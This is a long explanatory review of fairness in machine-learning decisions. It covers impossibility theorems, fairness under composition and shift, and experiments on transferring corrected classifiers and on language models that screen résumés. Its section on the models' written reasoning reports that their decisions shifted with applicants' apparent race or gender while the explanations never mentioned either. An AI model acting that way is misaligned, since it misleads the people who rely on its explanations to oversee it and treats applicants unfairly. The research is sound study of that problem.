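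A common way to protect a fairness guarantee against change is to require it to hold for every population within some statistical distance of the training data. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that a distance large enough to allow for big changes in group sizes also includes populations whose features and outcomes have changed in unrelated ways. The guarantee must cover the worst of these populations, which makes it too weak to be informative about the change that someone actually expects.

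### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

A change in base rates can also make a set of fairness goals impossible to meet together. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered tools that give each person a probability score, and three conditions on the scores:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
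- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. A tool that almost satisfies all three must be close to one of these two exceptions. If base rates are equal, a tool can satisfy all three conditions, but it may not be useful. For example, it could give everyone the same score.

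Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. If PPV is the share of flagged people who truly have the outcome, then within any group

FPR = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they therefore cannot have both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. One exception is a PPV of 1, because a tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group. The other is a tool whose every flag is wrong, which has no practical use.

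In the base-rate example, PPV was 0.8 for both groups in the first city and fell to 0.5 for group B in the second. To restore group B's PPV to 0.8 while keeping its true positive rate at 0.8, the company would have to cut the group's false positive rate to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Group A's would still be 0.20, so equalized odds would fail.

Chouldechova's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend got a high-risk label almost twice as often as white defendants who did not. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the Florida data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a tool with equal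 PPVs and equal true positive rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Improving one fairness measure does not always worsen the others, although people sometimes misread these theorems to mean that it does. When the warehouse company first lowered its cut-off for group B, its decisions began to satisfy equalized odds, and the impact ratio rose from 0.60 to 0.88. But predictive parity got worse. Before the change, 80% of the people recommended from each group were qualified (80 of 100 and 24 of 30), and afterwards the figure for group B was 73% (32 of 44). With base rates of 50% and 40% and a model that made mistakes, the company could not have had both equalized odds and predictive parity, but it could have narrowed both gaps if it had started from a model that did badly on both.

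A mitigation may pass several fairness tests at once because base rates are equal across groups in the test data, which developers sometimes arrange by choosing how many examples of each kind to include. If base rates differ when the system is in use, it may have to fail at least one of those tests. The theorems do not establish which failure matters least, because that depends on the consequences.

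### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

All of these results concern one model that makes one decision. In practice, the model is usually part of a larger procedure, and correcting it may not improve the overall outcome. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) study this problem mainly in terms of *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good outcome.

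Dwork and Ilvento's leading example is online advertising. Suppose a man and a woman are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids with probability 0.5 to show each of them its advertisement. A seller of household goods, which outbids the employer whenever both compete, bids for the woman with probability 0.6 and for the man with probability 0.2. The seller may have a legitimate reason, such as a real difference in what the two tend to buy. The woman then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the man with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks that each distinguish between some people, some individually fair classifiers, though not necessarily all, become unfair when they compete in this way, whatever rule settles the ties.

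The employer might try to correct the gap by bidding more for women, but Dwork and Ilvento describe how that could fail. If the household-goods seller bids most for new mothers, the employer's higher bids will mostly reach women who are not mothers. The job ad could then reach equal numbers of men and women while mothers still hardly ever see it. The employer would probably not notice, because it may have no data on who is a parent and may be barred from collecting any.

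Repeated applications can also make equal acceptance rates unequal. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of group A has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to be accepted. Both groups then have a 75% acceptance rate on a single application. If everyone applies twice and the decisions are independent, 93.75% of group B and 87.5% of group A are accepted at least once. Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as more of a technicality, because the individuals' chances of acceptance have moved closer together.

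The case closest to hiring is a sequence of steps that each remove some people. The overall impact ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, so two steps with ratios of 0.85 each pass the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio of 0.72 fails it. For the recruiter in the first city, the ratio similarly fell from 0.88 at the screening step to 0.55 at the interview step.

In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) proved a matching result for true positive rates. If both steps are fair to people who are qualified for the job, so is the whole process. But the first step often judges something other than whether people are qualified for the job. A screen can be fair to people with good résumés and still remove capable people in one group who never got advice on writing one. Later steps may be unable to correct this, because an employer can hire only people it interviewed.

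Later decisions can also depend on who else was selected earlier. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, give the example of a company that hires a team and later promotes one member. Suppose two equally able people have the same chance of being hired, but the company tends to put one of them on a stronger team. That person is less likely to be promoted, even if the company always promotes the best performer. Dwork and colleagues proved that there is no general limit on how unfair such a process can be, even with only two steps, and that simple audits can miss the unfairness.

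One remedy, which Dwork and Ilvento suggest for competing advertisers, is for the platform to first draw one advertiser by lottery, with the same odds for every user, and only then let that advertiser decide whether to bid. This keeps each advertiser's decisions fair without changing its classifier, but the platform shows fewer advertisements. Whoever runs the whole process has to adopt the remedy, and a vendor that corrects only its own model usually can't.

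### Guarantees for a known shift

Researchers have also built corrections that keep working under a known kind of shift. Asiaee and Aryan's method for base-rate shifts needs no outcomes from the new setting. It estimates each group's new base rate from the new applications, adjusts the scores to match, and picks a cut-off for each group so that selection rates are equal. In the example, the company would see that the model now recommends 32% of group B. If the error rates have not changed, group B's new base rate π satisfies 0.32 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π), so π is 0.2.

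They tested this on about 48,000 US census records, which they resampled to create different base rates in the new setting. In one test, the gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 0.189 to 0.013, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. In a simulation, the method cut the selection-rate gap from 0.106 to 0.020 but widened the equalized-odds gap from about 0.03 to 0.15. Choosing new cut-offs to equalise selection rates, without adjusting any scores, did almost as well, with a gap of 0.023.

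That comparison suggests that demographic parity is easy to restore whatever the cause of the shift, because selection rates are easy to count. But the organisation must know each person's group and be free to use different cut-offs for different groups. US employers may not set different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

The estimate of the base rate is much more fragile. Suppose group B underwent the covariate shift instead, so that the model recommends 20% of the group. The same equation becomes 0.20 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π), which gives π = 0. The company would conclude that nobody in group B is qualified, when 32% are.

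Taturyan and colleagues address changes in the relative size of groups, assuming that P(X, Y | A), the distribution of features and outcomes within each group, stays fixed. Under that assumption, a given model's gap in selection rates between groups stays the same, but its overall selection rate can change. If a model recommends 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall rate can fall anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix of applicants. Their method blends models trained on differently weighted data to narrow the gap and keep the overall rate near a chosen target. When they trained on Census Bureau survey data from California and tested on 11 other states, the method kept the overall rate closer to its target than the methods they compared it with. The rate still varied somewhat between states, which they attribute to the states differing in more than group sizes.

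An and colleagues go furthest, giving conditions under which equalized odds carries over even to settings with unfamiliar features. Their proof requires a "teacher" model that is already reasonably fair and accurate in both the old and the new setting. They acknowledge that no such model is available in practice, so the method they use only approximates the one they analysed.

Some of these assumptions are easy to check. An organisation that records group membership can count how many people from each group apply and compare new applications with old ones. This comparison can sometimes rule out a pure base-rate shift. For instance, if the true and false positive rates were 0.8 and 0.2, a pure base-rate shift would leave them unchanged, and the model would recommend between 20% and 80% of any group. A selection rate of 10% would therefore show that something else had changed. But a rate of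 32% would not confirm a base-rate shift, because a covariate shift could also produce it.

Confirming the kind of shift requires knowing the outcomes in the new setting. Chen and colleagues knew them because their data came from a Census Bureau survey that includes people's incomes. Their statistical test on about 1.6 million records suggested that differences between states were closer to covariate shifts, while changes within a state from 2014 to 2018 were closer to base-rate shifts, though neither assumption held exactly. Asiaee and Aryan resampled census data in a way that made their assumption true, so their results show that the method works when the assumption holds but give little evidence of how often it does.

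An employer is in a worse position than either team because it never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job. Even with years of records, it could calculate a true positive rate only for the applicants it hired, not for all applicants. It could fill this gap by hiring some rejected applicants at random, but few employers would accept the cost. A benefits agency can collect the equivalent data more cheaply by checking a random sample of claims alongside those its model flags.

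## Experiments that move corrected classifiers to new places and tasks

The warehouse company could *move* the corrected model to a second city, keeping the cut-offs from the first. Or it could *refit* the method, running the same threshold-adjustment procedure on the second city's records to get new cut-offs.

Good results from refitting do not show that a model is safe to move unchanged, because new cut-offs can make up for differences between two cities that would make the old ones fail. Refitting also takes more data, since the company needs to know each person's group in the new city and, for equalized odds, who turned out to be qualified. A vendor that sells one finished model to many employers is moving it without refitting, so a study that refits a method on many datasets is weak evidence of how the model will work for those employers.

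*Retiring Adult* (2021) made both questions easier to study by providing datasets from US census surveys for predicting outcomes such as income, public health insurance coverage and travel time. Its experiments tested how much corrections achieve in different states, and what happens when the data come from another state or year. Several later experiments use its income data.

### Moving a corrected model

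Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, moved a corrected model between intensive-care units in one hospital. The model used records from a patient's first 24 hours to predict whether they would stay more than three days. The researchers trained it on data from the medical, surgical and trauma units, which had 17,641 patients, then applied it to 10,442 patients in the two cardiac units.

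Adjusting the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.00001 in the general units and cut the largest difference in accuracy between age groups from 7 percentage points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same correction increased the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy difference from about 7 points to 11.4. A separate correction for demographic parity also reduced the gap to 0.00001 in the general units but slightly increased it in the cardiac units, to 0.078.

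This is unusually clear evidence of a correction failing to transfer, because Schrouff and colleagues also ran the uncorrected model on the cardiac patients. The correction probably failed because the original bias had a different pattern there. The uncorrected model served patients aged 45 to 64 relatively badly in the general units but relatively well in the cardiac units, so a correction that favoured them would have added to their advantage in the cardiac units. The model also had no information about why patients had come to hospital, which differed between the units and affected almost everything else about them. Statistical tests found differences in patients' ages, other illnesses and treatments, so the change did not fit any of the simple kinds of shift for which theorists have proved guarantees.

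One hospital and one correction method aren't enough to establish how often this happens. The same paper also describes an uncorrected model for identifying skin conditions. On cases from two US states, the model's accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, so developers with only those data would have seen almost nothing to correct. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points.

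AI can infer a patient's demographic group from a chest X-ray. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether models use this information as a shortcut to a diagnosis. They examined gaps between groups in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, on data like the training data and on outside data. The X-rays came from six datasets around the world. If a model relies on a link between group and disease that holds at one hospital, a correction tuned there may not suit a hospital where the link is weaker.

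Taturyan and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence for moving a model. Their method for handling changes in group sizes kept a California model's overall selection rate fairly steady across 11 other states. They also moved models corrected by two standard methods, with the same limit on unfairness. In states with a larger share of white residents, the models from both standard methods predicted high incomes for too few people to meet the target rate.

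However, the target was the share of people whom an uncorrected model predicted to be high earners in California. In a poorer state, fewer people earn that much, so a model that kept predicting high incomes at California's rate would make more mistakes. A steady overall rate also does not show that the gap between groups stayed small. Taturyan and colleagues compare how methods trade off that gap against accuracy, and describe their own method's accuracy in the other states as generally higher than or comparable to that of its competitors. This result is respectable but less striking than the steady overall rate.

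### Refitting one method on many datasets

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) refitted one threshold-adjustment method in each of eight evaluations. The method, from the free software toolkit Fairlearn, chooses cut-offs for each group. Narla fitted it on one part of each dataset and tested it on another, so none of the evaluations tested a model on a different dataset. Two evaluations used the same law school records, so the eight evaluations cover seven independent sources.

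The table gives results for gradient boosting, a common type of model that combines many small decision trees. The gap is the difference in selection rates between the groups selected most and least often, and the method was set to remove it.

| What the model predicted | Groups compared | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 0.342 | 0.014 | 15.9 |
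| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | Race | 0.857 | 0.571 | None |
| High income | Race | 0.302 | 0.373 | 3.5 or less |
| High use of health care | Race | 0.092 | 0.013 | 7.1 to 13.3, depending on the model |
| Student performance in maths | Sex | 0.237 | 0.215 | 7.6 |
| Default on a consumer loan | Income band | 0.024 | 0.018 | Not measured |
| Default on an agricultural loan | Business type | 0.009 | 0.031 | Not measured |

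Narla tested two or three types of model in each evaluation. The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was initially above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was initially below 0.05.

The five failures among the large gaps are mostly measurement problems. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one has a selection rate of 0% or 100%, so a single prediction could determine the gap. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, the correction reduced the COMPAS gap in the table from 0.361 to 0.200, rather than from 0.857 to 0.571, and the income gap fell from 0.302 to 0.078 instead of rising. By this measure, the correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases.

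The last failure involved a random forest, another model made of decision trees, that predicted maths performance. Narla had chosen its cut-offs using the students it had trained on. The model had nearly memorised those students, so its scores for them were a poor guide to its scores for others. With these cut-offs the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363, but with cut-offs chosen on other students it fell to 0.007. An organisation could easily make the same mistake, since Fairlearn's own examples choose cut-offs on the training data.

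This is good evidence that threshold adjustment, when carefully refitted, can narrow large gaps in many settings, but it does not always narrow them enough. Even with the tiny groups excluded, the corrected COMPAS models had gaps of 0.16 to 0.20, while researchers often treat anything below 0.1 as acceptable.

There is weaker evidence that the method harms models that were already nearly fair. All four cases come from the two loan datasets, and the largest increase in the gap was from 0.009 to 0.031. When a gap starts that close to zero, random variation alone is more likely to widen than narrow it.

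The consumer loans show a more serious harm that the gap does not reflect. Before the correction, the model flagged borrowers in the lowest income band as likely to default 2.78 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to ideal, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income band. It had previously flagged under 4% of borrowers overall, and only 20% actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would turn away far more low-income borrowers than before.

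The fairness requirement may not explain all of this. Narla's corrected models also used a different objective, *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to accuracy among people who default and among people who do not. That objective alone can make a model flag many more people when defaults are rare. Narla did not run an uncorrected model with the same objective, so the accuracy losses in the table also combine the two effects. Those losses varied a lot. On the law school records, a random forest achieved nearly the same reduction as gradient boosting and lost only 1 point of accuracy.

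### Six corrections at one college

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (*Fairness Theatre*, 2026) tested six published corrections on a task none of them was designed for, predicting which new college students will not finish their programmes. Many colleges buy early-warning systems that make this prediction, so that advisers can offer help. The college usually cannot inspect or retrain the vendor's model and can only adjust its outputs.

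The researchers could not run their corrections on the vendor's system, so they built a replica from the records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario. They set up the corrections on one part of the data and measured the results on 42,138 other students. This tests refitting on data from a single college. Before any correction, the replica predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students, and a student wrongly predicted to succeed gets no call from an adviser.

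Two of the six corrections had very little effect. One, which trained a small separate model for each group, changed 23 of the 42,138 predictions when applied to age and none when applied to gender or residency.

Two others improved a fairness measure but had serious drawbacks. One set each group's cut-off so that about half its members would count as likely to succeed. This brought selection rates close together but flagged about half of all students for help, while the college's advisers could handle perhaps 8% to 25%. The other nearly closed the gap between women's and men's true positive rates by predicting success for almost everyone. Among students who did not succeed, the share it wrongly marked as on track rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on the college's dashboard improve but the errors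 that affect students stay the same or get worse.

The remaining two corrections widened the gap between domestic and international students. Both assumed that the smaller group, here international students, was disadvantaged, but the model already predicted success for a larger share of them. One of the corrections changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and widened the gap from 16 to 20 percentage points. Among international students who did not succeed, the share wrongly marked as on track rose from 56% to 77%.

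McConvey and colleagues then reran both corrections, treating the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. One narrowed the gap to 8.6 points but missed more domestic students who needed help. The other changed nothing, because its remaining steps worked only for a minority group.

The researchers partly caused these failures, because they wrote the versions that equated a small group with a disadvantaged one and chose the 50% target. The results therefore show how a correction can contain an assumption that goes unnoticed until the setting changes, but not that the published methods would fail in the same way if their inventors set them up. For age and gender at this college, the smallest group did have the lowest predicted success rate, so testing only those traits would not have exposed the assumption.

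### Borrowing data from elsewhere

An organisation that wants to refit a model may have too few local records, especially for small groups. It could add records from other places. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this approach with data from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and tested the model on 400 patients from the first.

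The extra data often raised overall accuracy but did not help every group. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy for white and Black patients and reduced it for patients whose ethnicity the records listed as "other". Tan and colleagues tried to predict which data would help a group. They could not do so reliably from the number of patients from that group in the new data, the group's share of that data, or how closely those patients resembled the local ones.

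Some of this unpredictability may be noise. A group that makes up 5% of 400 test patients has 20 members, so one extra mistake lowers its accuracy by 5 percentage points. A better guide was whether the share of a group that the model predicted to have the outcome matched the share that had it. Using the added data and also calibrating the model's scores gave the best results for the groups. Both steps require outcomes from the new place, which an organisation may not have when it most needs them.

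### Checking a hiring correction with matched résumés

In all these experiments, the researchers judged corrections against recorded outcomes, which can be as biased as the warehouse managers' reviews. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) checked for this in hiring by changing the test labels while keeping the model and applicants the same.

Their data came from a large paired-application test in which Neumark, Burn and Button (2019) sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 US job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Employers called back 19% of the youngest group and 14% of the two older groups combined. Because the résumés for each opening were designed to show comparable skill and experience, this difference is good evidence of age discrimination.

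Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate these callback decisions, as an employer might when automating its screening. They tested a correction called *resampling*, a relative of reweighting. They randomly deleted from the training data older applicants who had received no callback, until both age groups had the same callback rate. In the test, each model recommended the 16% of applicants with the highest scores.

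They subtracted the false positive rate for older applicants from the rate for younger applicants. A false positive is someone the model recommends but the employer did not call back. A positive gap means that, among applicants who were not called back, the model recommends younger ones more often. An uncorrected random forest had a gap of +0.038. After resampling, the gap was −0.031, so the model now seemed to favour older applicants slightly.

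The researchers then repaired the labels in the test data. They used a random forest to estimate how much each applicant's chance of a callback would change if only their age changed. Guided by these estimates, they removed callbacks from some younger applicants and gave callbacks to some older ones until the rates were equal.

An invented example from the paper shows how much this can matter. Suppose employers rejected 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and the model recommended 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones. The false positive rates are 30% and 20%, a gap of 10 points. Suppose also that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model recommended 15 of them. The repair counts all 20 as rejected, so the younger group's rate rises to 45 / 120 = 37.5%. Finally, suppose 20 of the rejected older applicants should have had callbacks, and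 the model recommended 15 of them. The repair counts these 20 as callbacks, so the older group's rate falls to 5 / 80 = 6.25%. The gap is now 31.25 points, although the model's recommendations have not changed.

Results on the real data changed in the same direction. For the last column, the researchers removed some successful older applicants, which roughly doubled the difference in callback rates to 10 percentage points.

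| Training data | Test labels | Random forest's gap | Gap with discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | Original | −0.031 | −0.038 |
| Resampled | Repaired | +0.042 | +0.133 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +0.017 | +0.049 |

With repaired labels, the resampled model appears to favour younger applicants after all. The paper's headline figure of about 10% comes from a neural network, for which the gap was +0.095. Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap to +0.017 and lowered its score on the researchers' accuracy measure by about one percentage point.

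In real applicant pools, unlike in a designed experiment, age is correlated with other traits. Sariola and colleagues imitated this by dropping résumés until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones listed Spanish, a skill that employers in the study liked. The resampled neural network then had a gap of −0.11 on the original labels and +0.27 on the repaired ones. An employer relying on the original labels would have concluded that it needed to do more for younger applicants.

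The paper gives strong evidence that biased labels can reverse the conclusion about whether a correction works, but weaker evidence that resampling failed. It does not report results for an uncorrected model tested on repaired labels, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap resampling removed. Repairing the labels raised the resampled random forest's measured gap by 0.073. If it raised the uncorrected forest's gap by the same amount, that gap would be 0.038 + 0.073 = 0.111, and resampling would still have removed about 60% of it.

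The number of labels to change is well founded, since comparable résumés should get equal callback rates, but the choice of which applicants' labels to change is much more of a guess. The procedure as printed also selects the older applicants for whom the estimated effect of age was smallest, whereas according to the explanation in the text, it should select those whose outcomes were most likely decided by age. The model trained on repaired labels had an advantage in the final comparison because the same procedure produced the labels used to evaluate it.

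With matched résumés, a simpler check that needs no repair is to compare how often the model recommends younger and older applicants. Those rates depend only on the recommendations, so they are identical in the first two rows of the table. An employer applying the four-fifths rule would look at these rates, which can't be worked out from a gap in false positive rates.

The models also predicted callbacks poorly. Given one randomly chosen applicant who got a callback and one who did not, the random forest scores the first higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A screening tool with richer information might learn more of the employers' bias, or more about real qualifications.

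### What benchmark data leave out

The data in these experiments usually come from an earlier selection process, as do the warehouse company's records of its own hires. Consumer-loan data record repayment only for people who received a loan. At the Ontario college, some students may have succeeded because an earlier warning system got them help, and the records do not show which students these were.

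Nobody acted on the predictions, so the experiments cannot show whether staff would follow a corrected model equally for every group or how applicants would respond to it.

These experiments provide little evidence about small groups. The college's data had 154 students in a category that combined non-binary students with those whose gender was missing, and only 42 of them were in the test. Narla's minimum group size made the COMPAS results more reliable by leaving out eight people, but the improved figures therefore do not measure how the correction treated Asian or Native American defendants. The six corrections at the college also handled one trait at a time, so a correction for gender could leave older women no better off.

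Legal limits, such as the US ban on separate cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests, are also mostly missing from these experiments. Only Sariola and colleagues studied hiring, and their data covered one kind of discrimination in four lines of work. Employers therefore have little direct evidence about whether a corrected hiring model carries over from one workplace to another.

Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model is likely to be used, and running the model there without letting it influence decisions. An employer could do this with a corrected screening model by recording its recommendations while recruiters work as usual. By also running the uncorrected model on the same applicants, the employer could measure how much of the reduction in the selection-rate gap had carried over, before the software affected who got interviews.

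## Experiments with language models that screen job applicants

An employer can screen applications with a language model without training the model. The employer gives it an instruction, a job description and a résumé, and asks whether to interview the applicant. If the answers favour one group, the quickest correction is an anti-bias prompt, which researchers can easily test with paired applications.

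### Anti-bias prompts in short scenarios

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 decisions, including job offers, loans and visas. Each question described a person in about a paragraph. The researchers filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 questions. They recorded the probability p that the model gave to "yes", which was always the favourable answer.

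The discrimination score is the average difference in the log odds of a "yes", log(p / (1 − p)), between a group and a baseline of 60-year-old white men. A score of 1 means that a group would have a 73% chance of a "yes" where the baseline had 50%. Without correction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial differences were much smaller when only a name signalled the person's race.

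Several anti-bias prompts nearly removed these differences. One told the model that considering protected characteristics was illegal, and another asked it to imagine the profile with those characteristics removed. With either prompt, the average score was about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. The corrected decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the prompts had not simply made the model give everyone the same answer.

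Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the questions in other styles. Emotional language increased the bias and a formal bulleted list reduced it, but its direction stayed the same. They tested the anti-bias prompts only on the original style, so the study did not show whether the prompts would also work on reworded questions. They also warned that longer documents, such as résumés, could change the results.

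### Adding a company's details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took up that question. They used real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names and pronouns to signal a Black or white man or woman. The model had to say whether to interview each person. Every request included one of four anti-bias prompts:

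- A brief reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
- A prompt based on one from Tamkin and colleagues, which forbids favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them.
- An instruction to look for hidden assumptions, such as an unnecessary requirement that might exclude more people from a protected group.
- A long statement about fair hiring, which warns against replacing one kind of bias with another.

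In the simple version, the request contained little about the employer. In the realistic version, Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, usually its locations, and a description of its culture from its careers page. The table shows the interview rate for Black applicants minus the rate for white applicants, averaged over the four prompts, with Meta as the company.

| Model | Gap in the simple version (percentage points) | Gap with Meta's details |
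|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

With Meta's details, Mistral recommended 45.5% of Black applicants and 33.9% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. None of the four prompts was clearly best. Averaged over the seven models, the racial gap ranged from about 6 points with the prompt based on Tamkin and colleagues to about 8 with the long statement.

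Meta's careers page mentions wanting people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the model to favour some groups. Karvonen and Marks removed all such language and found gaps of similar size in the three commercial models.

Another experiment added a rule that only candidates in roughly the top 10% should get an interview. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the average racial gap with Meta's details was between 0 and 4 points. Adding the top-10% rule raised it to between 5 and 8 points. When few applicants are recommended, a gap in points can understate the relative difference. With the third prompt and this rule, GPT-4o recommended 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of white applicants, a gap of only 6.3 points but an impact ratio of 0.50.

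Results for one company were a poor guide to results for another. With General Motors' details and the top-10% rule, Mistral's gap was 5.7 points, half what it was with Meta's details alone, while Gemma-2's more than doubled to 5.3 points. An employer that chose Gemma-2 for its small gap in the Meta test would have had a gap only 0.4 points smaller than Mistral's in this one.

This is strong evidence that a model given the same anti-bias prompt can pass a simple bias test and fail a more realistic one. It is weaker evidence that the prompts stopped working, because the paper reports no results without an anti-bias prompt in either version. Without the prompts, the gap with Meta's details might have been 20 points, in which case they still removed a good part of it. They may also have had no effect, or have contributed to the preference for Black and female applicants.

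### What the written reasoning left out

An employer may not be able to detect such bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of three commercial models for references to race or gender, and also asked GPT-4o to look for them. Neither search found any, even in conditions with clear gaps. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and again found no mention of either.

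In one case, the model accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. Both explanations praised the applicant's long technical experience and noted that it came from military work. The first called these skills transferable, while the second treated the military background as a reason to doubt that the applicant was in the top tier.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring decisions using Karvonen and Marks's résumé data. They found gaps of about 3 to 5 points that mostly went unmentioned in the models' reasoning. Five models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The gaps were smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found, perhaps because every model had to reason before answering.

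Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed demographics in its reasoning. In one test, it mentioned race in 67.5% of answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. This makes Grok's reasoning easier to monitor, but a mention of race does not prove that race affected the decision. When the reasoning doesn't mention race, the employer has even less evidence, so it needs to compare the model's decisions on matched résumés.

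### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks also tried an internal edit. To build it, they used the short scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues instead of résumés, so every result on résumés is a test of transfer. The edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on descriptions of people from two groups, such as Black and white applicants. At each layer, or stage of the model's computation, average the activations for each group. Call the averages m₁ and m₂.
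2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, u, associated with race.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½(m₁·u + m₂·u). The dot product, written ·, measures how far an activation lies along u.
4. While the model reads a new résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

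Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which vary equally, and the group averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2). The direction would be (1, 0) and the midpoint along it would be 3. Activations of (6, 4) and (2, 4) would both become (3, 4). The model could no longer tell them apart by the first number, but the second number, which might carry information about experience, would stay the same.

The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer and every word or word fragment. They could edit only the four models whose internals are public, not the commercial ones. They kept the four anti-bias prompts in place, and the next table shows the results with Meta's details, again averaged over those prompts. The last column gives the loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

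| Model | White applicants recommended, before → after | Black applicants recommended, before → after | Loss on MMLU (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% → 33.2% | 45.5% → 32.7% | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% → 66.9% | 58.6% → 67.1% | 3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% → 86.5% | 85.1% → 86.9% | 1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% → 79.5% | 80.7% → 79.1% | 0.48 |

The edit brought the average racial gap below 1 point in every model, and did so again with General Motors' details and the top-10% rule. It also reduced the gaps when the researchers removed names and signalled race only through an alumni group. Some résumés listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. The largest average gap was 7.6 points in favour of the historically Black colleges before the edit, and 2.1 points in favour of the other two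 afterwards.

Karvonen and Marks ran the models with and without the edit on the same new résumés, which provides the best evidence so far that a correction for a language model can carry over. The remaining gaps that they describe as always below 2.5 points are averages over four prompts, and an employer would use only one. With the third prompt, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

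After the edit, Gemma-3 12B also recommended many more people from both groups, a change that neither the gap nor the MMLU score reflects. The recommendation rate for white applicants rose by 18.6 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but bringing one group up to the other's level cannot explain an increase for both. The experiment does not show whether the additional people were good candidates.

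### An edit that failed when the format changed

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a different internal edit. They tested two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented college admissions and hiring decisions. Each hiring profile listed a name, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals. Gemma favoured white and Asian names over Black and Latino ones, while LLaMA favoured Asian and Latino names over Black and white ones.

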